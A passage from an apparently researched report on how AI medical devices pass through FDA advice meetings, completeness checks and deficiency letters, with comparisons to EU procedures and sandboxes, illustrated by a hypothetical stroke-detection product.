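| Within another 30 days | The FDA returns any corrections |
| 15 days after that | The corrected minutes become final, unless the company objects |

The company can cancel the meeting if the written feedback settles everything. Otherwise it should spend the hour on answers it finds unclear or disagrees with. The NIH advises against using the time to pitch the product or repeat what is already in the package. New data won't help either, because the reviewers will have had no time to study them. A company that has changed its plan since filing the request needs to send a supplement.

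The applicant writes the minutes, and nobody may record the meeting. The minutes summarise the discussion, any agreements and what each side will do next, and the applicant can't add points that no one raised. If the two sides disagree about the minutes, they hold a call, and the FDA then documents either the resolution or the continuing disagreement.

Precise wording matters because the minutes and the written feedback together form the official record of the advice. If the minutes say "The FDA agreed that five US hospitals would be acceptable if they used at least three brands of scanner," both sides have a record of the terms, and a new reviewer can check whether the company met them. A vague sentence such as "The FDA was comfortable with the proposed sites" will be of little use a year later. If the meeting takes place on day 75 and everyone uses the full time allowed, the minutes become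 final on day 135, so a company that wants a settled record before it starts its study should allow four and a half months.

### How far the FDA stands by its advice

The FDA intends to stand by its advice if the later submission matches what the company described, unless an important new issue arises that affects safety or effectiveness. For example, researchers might discover a new risk, or hospitals might adopt a better way of detecting early strokes. The advice can also stop applying if the company changes the intended use or the technology. When the agency changes its position, it must explain why in writing, and the reviewers need management's agreement.

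Advice also goes out of date, so a company that has not started the study within a year of receiving the advice should check that it still applies.

The company is free to ignore the advice, though it should explain why in its submission. It should also cite the earlier request in its cover letter. Otherwise the FDA won't link the request to the submission in its records, which may slow the review and leave the product out of any later analysis of how well the programme works. Companies that followed the advice have more reason to cite their requests than companies that didn't, so such an analysis could make the programme look better than it is.

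### How many companies ask

FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) gives figures for Pre-Submissions on all medical devices, not only those with AI. The FDA's fiscal year ends on September 30.

| Fiscal year | Requests | Average days to written feedback | Turned away at first check | Answered requests followed by a meeting | Companies' minutes on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
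| 2023 | 3,843 | 62 | 1.1% | 54% | 76% |
| 2024 | 4,140 | 62 | 0.9% | 55% | 81% |
| 2025 | 4,431 | 62 | 1.0% | 55% | 81% |

The average wait barely changed while requests rose by 15%. In fiscal 2025 the FDA met its deadline for written feedback about 97.5% of the time, although its slowest answer took 307 days.

The low rejection rate is little evidence of the quality of the questions. The acceptance checklist mainly covers whether the company has given a purpose, a description of the device, specific questions and a plan for a later submission. If staff do not check a request within 15 days, the FDA counts it as accepted, as it did 154 times in fiscal 2025.

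The figures may also miss some delays. Li and Newberger (2025), in *To Meet or Not to Meet*, report that after staff cuts at the FDA, at least one office stopped scheduling meetings until the company had received written feedback and decided that it still wanted to meet. They expected this to push some meetings to three months or more after the request. The FDA counted only 153 meetings not scheduled by day 30 in fiscal 2025, up from 130 the year before. But according to Li and Newberger, its database automatically enters a placeholder meeting on day 75, so the official count could be too low.

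### Changes proposed for fiscal 2028 to 2032

Every five years the FDA and the device industry negotiate how fast the agency should work in return for the fees companies pay. The current agreement expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, the draft of the next agreement, would change how companies ask for advice.

By December 30, 2027, the FDA would introduce a faster route for follow-up questions, the Focused Follow-Up Pre-Submission, which it intends to answer in writing within 45 days. The questions must follow directly from a Pre-Submission that closed in the last 180 days and must concern a single substantial topic. The company can send about ten pages, excluding images, and can't ask for a review of a full clinical protocol. If a request doesn't qualify, the FDA handles it as an ordinary Pre-Submission. The stroke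 company could use this route to check a revised reference standard after the first round of advice. The 45 days are not a firm commitment, because the FDA's formal target is still to answer 90% of all Pre-Submissions within 70 days, or five days before a meeting if that is sooner.

Companies could also ask a reviewer very simple questions directly. These would have to fit in about 5,000 characters and take one person no more than about half an hour to answer.

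The FDA proposes to charge $2,000 for certain initial Pre-Submissions and to credit the money against the fee for the later marketing submission. Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* (2026) explains that follow-up requests would remain free and that devices in the FDA's breakthrough programme would be exempt. With the credit, only companies that never file would bear the cost, including those that dropped a poor product because of the advice. That is an odd group to charge, but $2,000 is small compared with the cost of preparing the request.

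**A right to supervisory review.** If a company believes that new Pre-Submission feedback contradicts earlier Pre-Submission feedback, it would have 60 days to request a supervisor's review. This right would not cover a later deficiency letter that contradicts the feedback. In that case, the company would have to rely on the existing rule that such changes need management's agreement.

None of this is law yet. An FDA notice in the Federal Register (2026) said in July that the recommendations could still change, and the fee requires amending the statute. The FDA held a public meeting on August 5, and comments closed two days later, according to Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy. MichBio's *Stakeholders Generally Back Draft MDUFA VI Letter Despite Concerns* says the final recommendations are due to Congress by January 15, 2027. Congress must then pass new legislation before the current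 agreement expires. Anyone planning a request for late 2027 should budget for the fee but not rely on the 45-day route.

### Structured dialogue in Europe

An EU manufacturer can talk to its notified body before it applies and during the assessment. This is known as structured dialogue, and the EU's coordination group for medical devices encouraged it in 2022, when manufacturers were struggling to get certificates under the new device law. The two sides can discuss the product's risk class, the timetable, and whether the planned clinical evidence addresses the legal requirements. The device law has no equivalent of the FDA's 70-day target.

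The law bars notified bodies from consulting on the design, construction or marketing of a device they assess, although they may explain requirements and exchange technical information. The EU's AI Act similarly bars the bodies it covers from consultancy that could compromise their independence. For the stroke software, a notified body could say that the plan includes no evidence on thick-slice scans even though the intended use covers them. It should not design the missing study or suggest how to change the model so that it passes. FDA reviewers also decline to design studies, but the agency says this is because it lacks the resources.

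The ban on consultancy matters more in Europe because the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, but the ban doesn't stop it from holding early conversations with several and picking the most accommodating.

EU law allows manufacturers of the riskiest devices to consult an independent expert panel about their clinical strategy before starting clinical work. The panel is separate from the notified body, which later assesses the device. The manufacturer must give due consideration to the panel's views and document them, but can't claim any right based on them during that assessment. The notified body remains free to disagree with the panel.

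### Testing under supervision

A regulatory sandbox goes further than advice on a plan by letting the company test its product under a regulator's supervision before approval, within agreed limits. The regulator can see problems that neither side would have thought to ask about, such as emergency staff ignoring the alerts during a busy shift. Supervising a test takes far more staff time than writing an answer, so sandboxes can serve only a small share of applicants.

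In 2024 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, began piloting the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices. The pilot used a small number of products to study language models that invent information, how to explain a model's output in a way clinicians can use, and how to detect falling performance after sale. It helped to identify where companies and regulators had no agreed way to produce evidence. Taking part did not bring approval. Because the pilot had so few products and no comparison group, it can't show whether participants went on to make better submissions.

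The EU's AI Act requires each member state to provide access to at least one sandbox, its own or a shared one. The provider and the authority agree on a plan. The authority then supervises the work, gives guidance on risks and legal duties, and can suspend testing if it finds a significant risk that no one can adequately reduce. Small companies get priority and generally take part for free. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to other people.

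At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the provider did and what was learned. Notified bodies and market regulators must take the report "positively into account" and use it to speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. The report's value should depend on the tests it describes. A report that the stroke software worked well for two months in one hospital would be good evidence of how staff use it, but weak evidence of how it performs with other hospitals' scanners.

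The United States may get something similar for medical software. Innolitics notes that the draft fee agreement also commits the FDA to offering pilots and sandboxes in which makers of new digital health products can show what authorisation would require.

### Can an adviser judge the result fairly?

A reviewer who helped shape a study may find it awkward to call it inadequate later. If FDA staff accept the stroke company's choice of five hospitals, and the results then show that nearly all the small strokes came from one of them, rejecting the evidence would look like a reversal, and the company would certainly present it as one. Personal contact may add to the pressure. Li and Newberger value meetings partly because a new company can start building a relationship with the agency, which they hope will last until authorisation. That relationship is useful for clearing up misunderstandings,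 but a patient would want the reviewer to be as strict with that company as with one that never asked for a meeting.

The FDA's safeguards against changing its advice make this problem somewhat worse. A reviewer needs management's agreement and a written reason to depart from earlier advice, but not to stick to it, even when it was bad. The proposed right to supervisory review would give companies another way to challenge a change. These rules benefit applicants by protecting them from changing requirements, but they don't protect patients if the original advice was too lenient.

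On the other hand, agreeing on a plan early can make the judgment fairer. If the company and the FDA settle the reference standard, sample size and pass mark before anyone has seen the results, the company can't pick the most flattering analysis afterwards, and the reviewer can't add a requirement because the product seems unappealing. The rule against reviewing data in advance stops a company from repeatedly bringing results to the FDA until it finds a version the reviewers like.

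Whether advice strengthens the evidence also depends on what the advice is about. Following a recommendation to use MRI scans makes the study better at detecting missed strokes, even if the company does so only to please the FDA. Advice on how to word a claim or arrange a table can help reviewers understand the evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. Outsiders could tell from a written record which kind of advice a company received, but they usually can't see it because the FDA keeps Pre-Submissions confidential, subject to the disclosure laws.

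Using separate teams for advice and review, as the EU's expert panels do, would deal with the conflict more directly, but it would make the advice less reliable. Innolitics warns companies that feedback from staff who won't review their submission is of very little value, because the actual reviewers may see things differently. A reasonable compromise would be to let the same team advise and review, but have someone who took no part in the advice check the points it covered.

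### Staff time and small companies

The specialists who review submissions also give the advice. A good answer may save them a second review cycle, but a company can also take up their time with a product that it never submits. The FDA's draft agreement addresses this by limiting the target for timely feedback to 5,000 Pre-Submissions a year. Beyond that number, most companies would get feedback only as resources permit, and not at the expense of review deadlines. Accepted requests grew by about 7% a year between fiscal 2023 and 2025. At that rate, they would pass 5,000 in fiscal 2028, the first year of the agreement. But growth may already have stopped. The FDA received 1,097 requests in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, roughly the same pace as the year before. MichBio, a trade group, reports continuing concern about whether the agency has enough staff.

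Each request also takes a company an average of 137 hours to prepare, by the FDA's estimate, or about three and a half weeks of one person's work. The companies that most need advice often have the most trouble asking a question that the agency can answer. A large manufacturer has regulatory staff who know which proposals the agency has accepted before. A start-up with five engineers may not know that it needs to propose a reference standard, and the FDA will not choose one for it.

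Before that point, companies can read the FDA's public summaries of similar devices to see how they were tested, and can phone or email the agency's education staff with general questions. The NIH offers the small companies it supports practice meetings before they meet the reviewers. Publishing examples of good requests with the FDA's answers, after removing confidential details, would probably help more companies at less cost. The agency already publishes sample questions, but without the answers, newcomers can't tell how much detail was enough.

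## Passing the completeness check: checklists and templates

Once the stroke company files its 510(k), FDA staff have 15 days to decide whether the submission is complete enough to review. The review clock starts only with a version that passes, so time lost to a refusal does not count toward the agency's deadlines.

The FDA used to check little beyond the paperwork. Its *Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s* (2022) explains that staff let in many inadequate submissions and then spent a lot of time writing long letters to ask for what was missing. At the end of 2012, the agency published detailed checklists of the content a reviewer needs, which gave staff grounds to turn away a submission that left any of it out. The current checklist for an ordinary 510(k) is about 35 pages long.

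### What earns a "yes"

The screener first checks whether the product is a medical device, whether the submission has reached the right part of the agency and whether a 510(k) is the right route. If there are clinical studies, the screener also checks whether the company is on a list of firms whose data the FDA has questioned because of fraud, bribery or similar acts. This is the only opening question that bears on whether the data are credible, and it concerns the company's record, not the study.

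The screener then marks each required item as present, missing or not applicable. Staff will not normally refuse a submission for lacking a table of contents, but they can refuse one that is so disorganised or badly written that they cannot find or follow the evidence.

| Item | What the screener can confirm | What a reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Performance testing | The full report is there and describes how the company ran the test | Whether the results support the claim |
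| Comparison with the predicate | The company has described the similarities and differences | Whether the differences make the new product less safe |
| Earlier FDA advice | The company has listed its earlier requests, or stated that it made none, and explained how it dealt with the advice | Whether the company's response is good enough |

FDA staff are supposed to mark an item "yes" even if they can already see that the information is inadequate. Suppose the stroke company's software had to flag 95 of the 108 strokes in a test to meet the company's own target, but flagged 89. A full report of that failed test would still satisfy the checklist.

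A company can also submit an explanation in place of an item. If it leaves out its cybersecurity documents and writes that hospital firewalls make them unnecessary, the screener counts the item as present, and reviewers judge the explanation later. When staff refuse a submission, they may attach comments on weaknesses they noticed. The company does not have to address these comments to pass the check, but ignoring them would be unwise because reviewers will probably raise the same points.

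The FDA limits the check in this way so that different screeners reach the same decision. A screener who tried to judge the quality of a clinical study within 15 days would be rushing the full review, and companies could not predict the outcome from the published list.

A company whose submission is refused has 180 days to supply the missing items, and it keeps its file number and does not pay again. Staff can also ask for a missing item informally during the 15-day check. If staff don't finish the check in time, the submission goes on to full review without it, which happened to 28 submissions in fiscal 2024.

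### The template that replaced most of the checklist

Since October 1, 2023, nearly all 510(k) applicants have had to use eSTAR, a free interactive PDF form from the FDA. The FDA's *Electronic Submission Template for Medical Device 510(k) Submissions* (2023) describes how it works. The form adds questions based on the applicant's answers. For example, a company that reports clinical testing has to attach the study documents and any applicable financial disclosures. When the applicant has filled in every required section, the form displays "eSTAR Complete". The sections follow the template that FDA reviewers use for their own notes, so reviewers find each piece of evidence where they expect it.

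Because the software checks for gaps, the FDA has replaced the old acceptance review for these submissions with a shorter technical screening, also done within 15 days. Staff confirm that the answers describe the device accurately and that each question requiring an attachment has at least one relevant document. If the stroke company answers that its software never connects to a network, but elsewhere describes it as receiving scans over the hospital's network, the screener can put the submission on hold. The company then has 180 days to send a complete replacement form. According to the FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*, staff still use the old checklist for submissions that arrive as plain electronic copies.

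The FDA's 2023 outline of the template has sections on software, cybersecurity and performance testing, but none on AI, and it does not mention training data or reference standards. The agency updates the form as its policies change, but a company with an AI device should also work through the FDA's draft guidance on such devices, because a completed form may still lack much of what reviewers will want.

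### Fewer failures, but as many rounds of review

In fiscal 2013, the first year of the detailed checklist, FDA staff turned away almost 60% of submitted 510(k)s at least once, according to Medtech Insight's *Industry, FDA Start To Settle Into 510(k) Refuse-To-Accept Program*, and companies complained that the agency was overdoing it. By fiscal 2023, the share that failed the first check had fallen to 20.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the template was compulsory, presumably because companies learned what the list required and staff became less strict or more consistent.

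Fiscal 2024 began on the day the template became mandatory, so the before-and-after comparison is unusually clean. The figures below come from the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The 2025 averages are provisional because many of that year's submissions were still under review or on hold.

| Submissions | Failed first check, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average review cycles, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (provisional) |
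|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 510(k)s | 20.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.58 |
| 510(k)s in the radiology office | 8.5% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 1.72 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| 510(k)s in the eye, respiratory and dental office | 44.5% | 9.8% | 13.8% | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.71 |
| 510(k)s in the neurology office | 30.9% | 8.9% | 9.6% | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| De Novo requests | 30.1% | 14.3% | 10.6% | 1.69 | 1.60 | 1.58 |

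At the 2023 rate, about 720 of the 510(k)s received in fiscal 2024 would have failed the first check. Only 190 did.

The average number of review cycles barely changed. An average of 1.67 means that roughly two in three submissions needed a second cycle, assuming few needed a third. The 2023 and 2024 averages each cover more than 3,000 decisions, so even a fall of 0.05 between those years would have been distinguishable from chance variation.

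The results for individual offices support the same conclusion. The failure rate fell by 35 percentage points in the office for eye, respiratory and dental devices, but by only six in the radiology office, which handles most AI devices, because the rate there was already low. If missing items had been a major cause of second rounds, the first office should have improved much more than the second, but the average rose very slightly in both.

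Under the old system, a company that failed the completeness check had to supply the missing items before anyone reviewed its evidence, and 659 of the 782 that failed in fiscal 2023 eventually did so. Reviewers were therefore reading complete submissions both before and after the change. With the template, companies fill the gaps before they file. This saves them a refusal and saves FDA staff a second check, but neither affects the number of review cycles.

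A completeness check is not meant to catch the remaining problems. For example, performance testing was among the reasons for every hold in the group of radiology AI devices that the FDA examined before refusing Harrison.ai's petition. Those companies had submitted test reports, but the reviewers found them insufficient.

### How much of the change the template explains

Failures may have fallen partly because the check became easier. FDA Law Blog's *The Rise of eSTAR for Medical Device De Novo Submissions* (2023) notes that the old acceptance review sometimes strayed into substantive issues, despite the FDA's instructions. The new screening gives staff less opportunity to do that, so some submissions that passed in 2024 would probably have failed in 2023.

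An easier check could also hide a real improvement in the evidence by letting in weak submissions that need more rounds. The direct effect looks small. Of the 510(k)s checked in fiscal 2023, 3.2% had failed the check and still not passed it by the end of 2025, compared with 1.1% of those from fiscal 2024. If the template let in the extra 2%, and each needed one more round than the average submission, the overall average would rise by about 0.02 rounds. An indirect effect is harder to measure. Screeners who overstepped their instructions may have pushed some companies to fix real weaknesses early, and the FDA would now have to raise those weaknesses in a deficiency letter.

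On the other hand, the comparison may understate the template's effect on the failure rate. Companies could use it voluntarily from September 2020, so some of the 2023 submissions had already benefited from it.

Failures also fell among De Novo requests, from 28 of 93 in fiscal 2023 to 11 of 77 in fiscal 2024, too large a drop to attribute to chance. But the FDA did not make the template compulsory for these requests until October 1, 2025, although it had been available since January 2022. Either many companies adopted it voluntarily, or something else reduced failures and may also explain part of the fall among 510(k)s. The published figures do not show how many De Novo applicants used the template. The average number of cycles for De Novo requests fell from 1.69 to 1.60, but with only 83 and 72 decisions, that could easily be due to chance.

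The 2025 average for 510(k)s, 1.58, probably does not show the improvement that was missing in 2024. Submissions that need only one round finish first, and on December 31, 2025, the FDA still had 1,016 of that year's 3,858 accepted submissions pending. If all the pending submissions end after two rounds, the average will be 1.70. The same calculation for the radiology office gives 1.83.

The rise in first-check failures from 5.4% to 7.4% is more reliable, because the FDA had finished nearly all of those checks. The rate was 7.3% among submissions checked in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Staff may have tightened the screening, or companies may have become more careless with a familiar form.

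These figures cover every kind of device. The FDA does not publish separate failure rates for AI, and even the radiology office reviews ordinary scanners as well as AI. The figures are good evidence that the template reduced incomplete filings, but they give no sign that it improved the evidence submitted.

### A randomised trial in a scientific journal

The FDA changed the rules for everyone at once, so nobody can compare companies that used the template with similar ones that did not. Scientific publishing offers a better experiment. The ARRIVE guidelines list what researchers should report about animal experiments, and many journals endorse them. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether requesting a completed checklist makes authors follow the guidelines.

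The team randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE between March and June 2015 into two groups. In one group, the journal's staff told authors that they had to complete the checklist and give the page where the manuscript dealt with each item. The other group went through the normal process. The authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment. Two trained assessors then scored each accepted paper without knowing its group, and a third settled any disagreements.

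None of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group or the 340 in the other group complied fully with the guidelines. The team also assessed 38 parts of the guidelines separately and found an improvement in only one. The share of papers that adequately described how the researchers housed and cared for the animals rose from 52% to 74%.

That detail is useful, but readers deciding whether to believe a result have more need to know whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random, whether the people measuring the outcome knew which animals were treated, how the researchers chose the sample size, and which animals they excluded. The checklist produced no detectable improvement in any of these. The trial was large enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in a single item, but it could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

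The way the journal used the checklist explains some of this. Staff sent one reminder, let the manuscript proceed even if the authors ignored it, and never compared a completed checklist with the paper, so nobody checked that items were on the pages the authors listed.

*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* covers 250 studies from 2018. In 18 of them, the authors claimed to follow the ARRIVE guidelines, but none of the 18 came close to full compliance. Three of the publications included a completed checklist, and the checklists did not match the papers. Authors had marked important matters, such as the animals' health, as "not relevant" or left them out. Three checklists are too few to estimate how common this is, but the FDA's rule that an explanation counts as an item allows the same behaviour.

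A stricter policy may work better. Hair and colleagues cite research on ten Nature journals that made a checklist compulsory at the first revision, after which reporting quality improved significantly compared with similar journals. The comparison was not randomised, and the journals may have differed in other ways. Still, authors revising a paper for a prestigious journal have a strong reason to do what the editors want.

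Timing limits what either kind of journal can achieve, because authors see the checklist only after they have finished the experiment. They can still add a sentence about how the animals were housed, but if they did not assign the animals at random, they can only disclose that. A company that opens the FDA's template after its study has the same problem. It can still describe a reference standard that it forgot to write up, but it cannot go back and obtain MRI scans that it should have taken during the study.

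### Using AI to check submissions

A language model can read every page of a submission, so it could compare the completed checklist with the documents, which PLOS ONE's staff did not do. The Bioinformatics Open Source Conference tried something similar in 2026. Its volunteer reviewers assess biology software that scientists have written and made public, and the organisers wanted to spare them the routine checks. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (Ohta, Harris and Carbon, 2026) describes the result.

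The organisers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to assess 60 submissions on six points, such as whether the software was available at the stated address and whether its licence matched the declared one. They tuned the instructions on past submissions with known outcomes. The scores went to the reviewers as advice and did not count towards the decision.

A second tool, Runabilly, goes beyond checking documents. It downloads the software into an isolated environment, tries to build it and runs its tests. Of the 44 submissions it tried, 17 built and passed. Another 18 seemed sound, but the tool could not test them fully because they needed resources it lacked, such as a large database or special hardware. In four, it found no software to build. Five counted as failures, but only one of these had broken code. The others had dead links or were not in a form the tool could build.

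Seventeen of the 28 reviewers answered a survey. All 15 who had looked at the results found them at least somewhat helpful, and ten of those thought the results saved them three minutes or more per submission. Nine always double-checked the AI's findings. Only two noticed any errors, and those were minor. This was a first attempt without a comparison group, and the survey measured whether reviewers liked the tool, not whether they made better decisions.

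The errors the organisers found came largely from their own rules. The AI sometimes failed submissions that declared a valid licence but lacked the licence file, although the organisers had meant these to get a middling score. A human screener would probably have guessed what they meant. Companies that use AI to check a safety submission can expect the same problem wherever the written standard is vague, as the EU's AI Act is on accuracy.

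The AI looked for signs that an AI agent had written most of the software, and found that one project's developers had deliberately removed such traces from their files. They had little to gain, because the conference did not penalise the use of AI. An applicant whose product depends on passing has far more reason to remove whatever the checker looks for. An applicant with access to the same tool can keep editing until the warnings stop. Some of those edits will fix real omissions, but others will only change the wording.

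Generative AI also makes completeness a weaker signal. Writing 30 competent documents used to require a company to give each topic at least some thought. Now it can generate a plausible risk analysis for every heading in an afternoon, and a screener who checks only that each document is present and relevant will pass them all.

### What carries over to safety evidence

Unlike an author at PLOS ONE, an FDA applicant faces staff who check that the attachments exist and can stop the submission. This is probably why the template reduced incomplete filings while the journal's checklist had so little effect. But nobody measured whether the underlying work improved in either case. The journal trial measured reporting, and the FDA counts failures and rounds. Finding out whether a checklist improves the evidence would require a study in which reviewers grade the evidence without knowing who used the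 checklist.

For a safety case, a screener could confirm that the top claim names a model version, that each sub-claim has evidence, and that an argument connects the two. These checks would catch the missing argument that Feakins and colleagues found in a published framework, but would miss the false premise in DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Similarly, Chinese officials can count the questions in a chatbot provider's test bank without learning whether the questions are hard.

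Better items would help. Many could require a fact that exposes a weakness, where at present a company can satisfy them with any relevant document:

| Instead of confirming that there is | Require the company to state |
|---|---|
| A test report | Which version it tested, which version it will sell and what changed in between |
| A description of the data | Every hospital that supplied training or test scans, and any that supplied both |
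| Results for subgroups | The number of strokes in the smallest subgroup |
| A statement that the model passed its safety tests | How many times the company ran the tests, and the result each time |

These take hardly any longer to check, and a reviewer can see at once that a subgroup contains four strokes. A company could still lie, but a false number is easier to disprove than a vague paragraph, particularly if officials occasionally ask for the underlying records. Given the results for each patient, an AI tool could routinely recalculate the sensitivity and look for patients who appear in both the training and test sets. Like Runabilly, it would often lack something it needed, such as the scans or the hospital system in which the product will run.

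The company also needs to see these items before it designs its study. If it knows it must report the smallest subgroup, it can recruit more patients from that group while this is still cheap. The FDA publishes its template, so a company can read it a year early, and a Pre-Submission is a good time to go through it.

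## Answering deficiency letters, and how often submissions fail

Once the stroke company's 510(k) passes the completeness check, specialists read its evidence for the first time. A lead reviewer coordinates and asks colleagues to assess particular parts, such as the statistics or cybersecurity. Within 60 days, they are supposed to clear the product, tell the company that only minor points remain, or send a deficiency letter, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2024*.

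Reviewers settle minor points by email or telephone while the review clock keeps running. They might ask for a missing engineering drawing, a change to the label or a clearer account of how the company ran a study. If such a point relates to a serious problem, or the company hasn't dealt with it, they can put it in the deficiency letter too.

A deficiency letter pauses the FDA's review clock, and the company then has 180 days to reply. Suppose the stroke company receives its letter on day 55 and takes 150 days to answer. If the FDA clears the software 33 days after that, the agency has used 88 days and met its 90-day target, but the company has waited 238. The FDA's on-time rate is therefore a poor guide to an applicant's total wait. For 510(k)s from fiscal 2025, the FDA made 98% of its decisions on time, but the average wait was 141 days. Companies used 66 of those days on average, and about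 one company in five used 150 or more.

### What a good letter contains

FDA guidance asks reviewers to build each deficiency from four parts. The reviewer identifies what the company submitted, explains what is wrong with it, explains why the problem affects the decision, and asks for something specific. One item in the stroke company's letter might read:

> Your test report gives a sensitivity of 87% on thick-slice scans, based on 31 strokes, 28 of them from one hospital. Your label allows thick-slice scans from any hospital, so we cannot tell whether the software is as effective as its predicate on other scanners. Please provide results from at least two more hospitals with different scanners, or limit the intended use to thin-slice scans.

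The company can see from this what would satisfy the reviewer, and it can either gather evidence or claim less. If the reviewer had written only "Please provide additional performance data," the company might have spent four months collecting thin-slice scans.

Reviewers have tended to leave out the third part, the effect on the decision. The FDA has promised the industry that a rising share of deficiencies will include a full statement of the reason, and it audits its own letters. In fiscal 2025 it examined 416 letters containing 1,824 deficiencies and found that 90% of the deficiencies came with a complete reason, against a target of 85%. For deficiencies about biocompatibility (whether a device's materials harm the body), the share rose from 65% in 2023 to 92% in 2025. The overall target rises to 95% in fiscal 2027, and the agency expects that to be hard to meet because it has already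 fixed the most common faults.

A letter contains between four and five deficiencies on average. If incomplete deficiencies were distributed randomly, about 38% of letters would contain at least one. A company that receives such a letter should ask for the reason behind the deficiency before starting new work.

### How to answer

A reply should repeat each deficiency in order, then supply what the reviewer asked for, supply something else that settles the same doubt, or explain why the doubt doesn't affect the decision. For the thick-slice problem, the easiest answer is to drop thick-slice scans from the intended use. The company loses some customers but needs no new patients, and it can add those scans later with a new submission.

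If the company wants to keep the claim, the 180-day limit becomes a constraint. A hospital that scans 20 suspected stroke patients a day would need 270 days to scan the 5,400 people required to find 108 new strokes, but three such hospitals would need only 90. The company could go faster by using old scans, as long as its developers have never seen them and it includes every eligible patient instead of picking clear cases.

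The company can also ask FDA staff to comment on its proposed reply before carrying it out, through a Submission Issue Request, which is part of the same programme as the Pre-Submission. Staff aim to answer within 21 days if the company asks within 60 days of the letter. The wait is worthwhile if the company learns, for example, that data from two more hospitals will be enough but that old scans from abroad will not.

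Some replies make the evidence worse. Suppose the software flagged 89 of 108 strokes when it needed 95. If the developers study the 19 it missed, adjust the model, run it on the same patients and report 97, they have in effect trained on the test set. Testing on new patients fixes this only if the company reports every attempt. At a true sensitivity of 85%, a single study of 108 strokes succeeds 24% of the time, but a company that runs three studies and submits the best one succeeds 56% of the time. A reviewer who receives a suspiciously good second result should ask how many studies the company ran.

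After the reply, the reviewers have only the rest of their 90 days, usually about five weeks. They may resolve minor remaining issues informally, but one serious deficiency without an adequate answer is enough for a refusal.

### Most submissions get a letter

According to MedTech Dive (2020), 63% of 510(k)s received a deficiency letter after the first reading in early 2020, almost the same share as in the two previous years. For the highest-risk devices, which need premarket approval, the share fell from 91% in 2016 to 63% in 2018, then rose to 75%.

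Between 60% and 69% of the 510(k)s from fiscal 2025 that the FDA had cleared or refused by the end of June 2026 received a deficiency letter. The FDA's current performance tables do not list this share, but two other figures in them give the range. These submissions went through an average of 1.69 review cycles, and every submission has at least one, so at most 69% can have had a second. The 40th percentile for the time companies held up the review was 18 days, so at least 60% of submissions must have been on hold at some point. The share has changed little since 2020.

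These limits leave out submissions that ended without a decision. The FDA deletes a submission when the company fails to answer a deficiency letter in time, so nearly all deleted submissions must have received one. The share of all accepted submissions that received a letter is therefore probably slightly higher.

A deficiency letter is the normal result of a first review, and a company should expect one when it sets its budget and launch date. Most companies that receive a letter go on to win clearance, so it is not a sign that the product will fail.

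### Does the FDA clear 95% or 83%?

For fiscal 2024, the FDA reports that it cleared 95% of the 510(k)s on which it reached a decision. It had accepted 3,462 for review and cleared 2,886 of them, or 83%. The 95% figure is higher because it excludes 425 submissions that companies withdrew or the FDA deleted.

| Fiscal 2024 submissions, as of June 30, 2026 | 510(k) | De Novo |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted for review | 3,462 | 72 |
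| Authorised | 2,886 | 29 |
| Refused | 141 | 18 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 230 | 13 |
| Deleted | 195 | 12 |
| Closed for other reasons or still pending | 10 | 0 |
| Authorised, as a share of those authorised or refused | 95% | 62% |
| Authorised, as a share of those accepted | 83% | 40% |

The choice of denominator matters even more when comparing the two routes. The FDA reports success rates of 95% for 510(k)s and 40% for De Novo requests, but it counts a withdrawal as a decision only for De Novo requests. The gap between the published rates is 55 percentage points. It falls to 33 points if withdrawals and deletions are excluded for both routes, or 43 if they are included for both. De Novo requests still succeed much less often, as one would expect of products with no predicate to follow.

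The share of accepted submissions that the FDA clears is the useful figure for an applicant deciding whether to file, because a company that gives up has no product to sell. The share cleared falls to 81% when measured against all 3,554 510(k)s the FDA received that year, including those that never passed the completeness check.

A company may withdraw a submission because reviewers have told it to expect a refusal, because it has run out of money, or because a competitor reached the market first. The published figures aren't broken down by reason, so the share of accepted 510(k)s that failed because of their evidence is somewhere between 4%, counting only refusals, and 16%, counting all withdrawals and deletions too. Some companies file again and succeed, so the failure rate is lower for products than for submissions.

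Clearance rates for recent years can look too high because the hard cases take longest to decide. Of the first 964 decisions on 510(k)s from fiscal 2026, 951 were clearances, or nearly 99%, but another 1,450 submissions were still pending. The figures for fiscal 2025 are close to complete, with 98 pending out of 3,867. Between 84% and 86% of that year's accepted submissions will end in clearance, depending on how those 98 are decided.

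**AI devices.** These figures also cover every kind of device. The FDA lists the AI devices it has authorised but doesn't publish the number it has refused, so nobody outside the agency can calculate a success rate for AI. The closest substitute is again the radiology office's record. The office accepted 455 submissions for 510(k) clearance in fiscal 2024. The FDA cleared 411 of them (90%) and refused 11, companies withdrew 24, and the agency deleted nine.

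That is better than the average for all devices, but the figure for AI alone may be worse, because the same office also reviews new versions of ordinary scanners, which are easier cases than new algorithms. A company with a new AI product should probably expect a deficiency letter, and a good chance of clearance if it can answer it.

### Refusals in Europe

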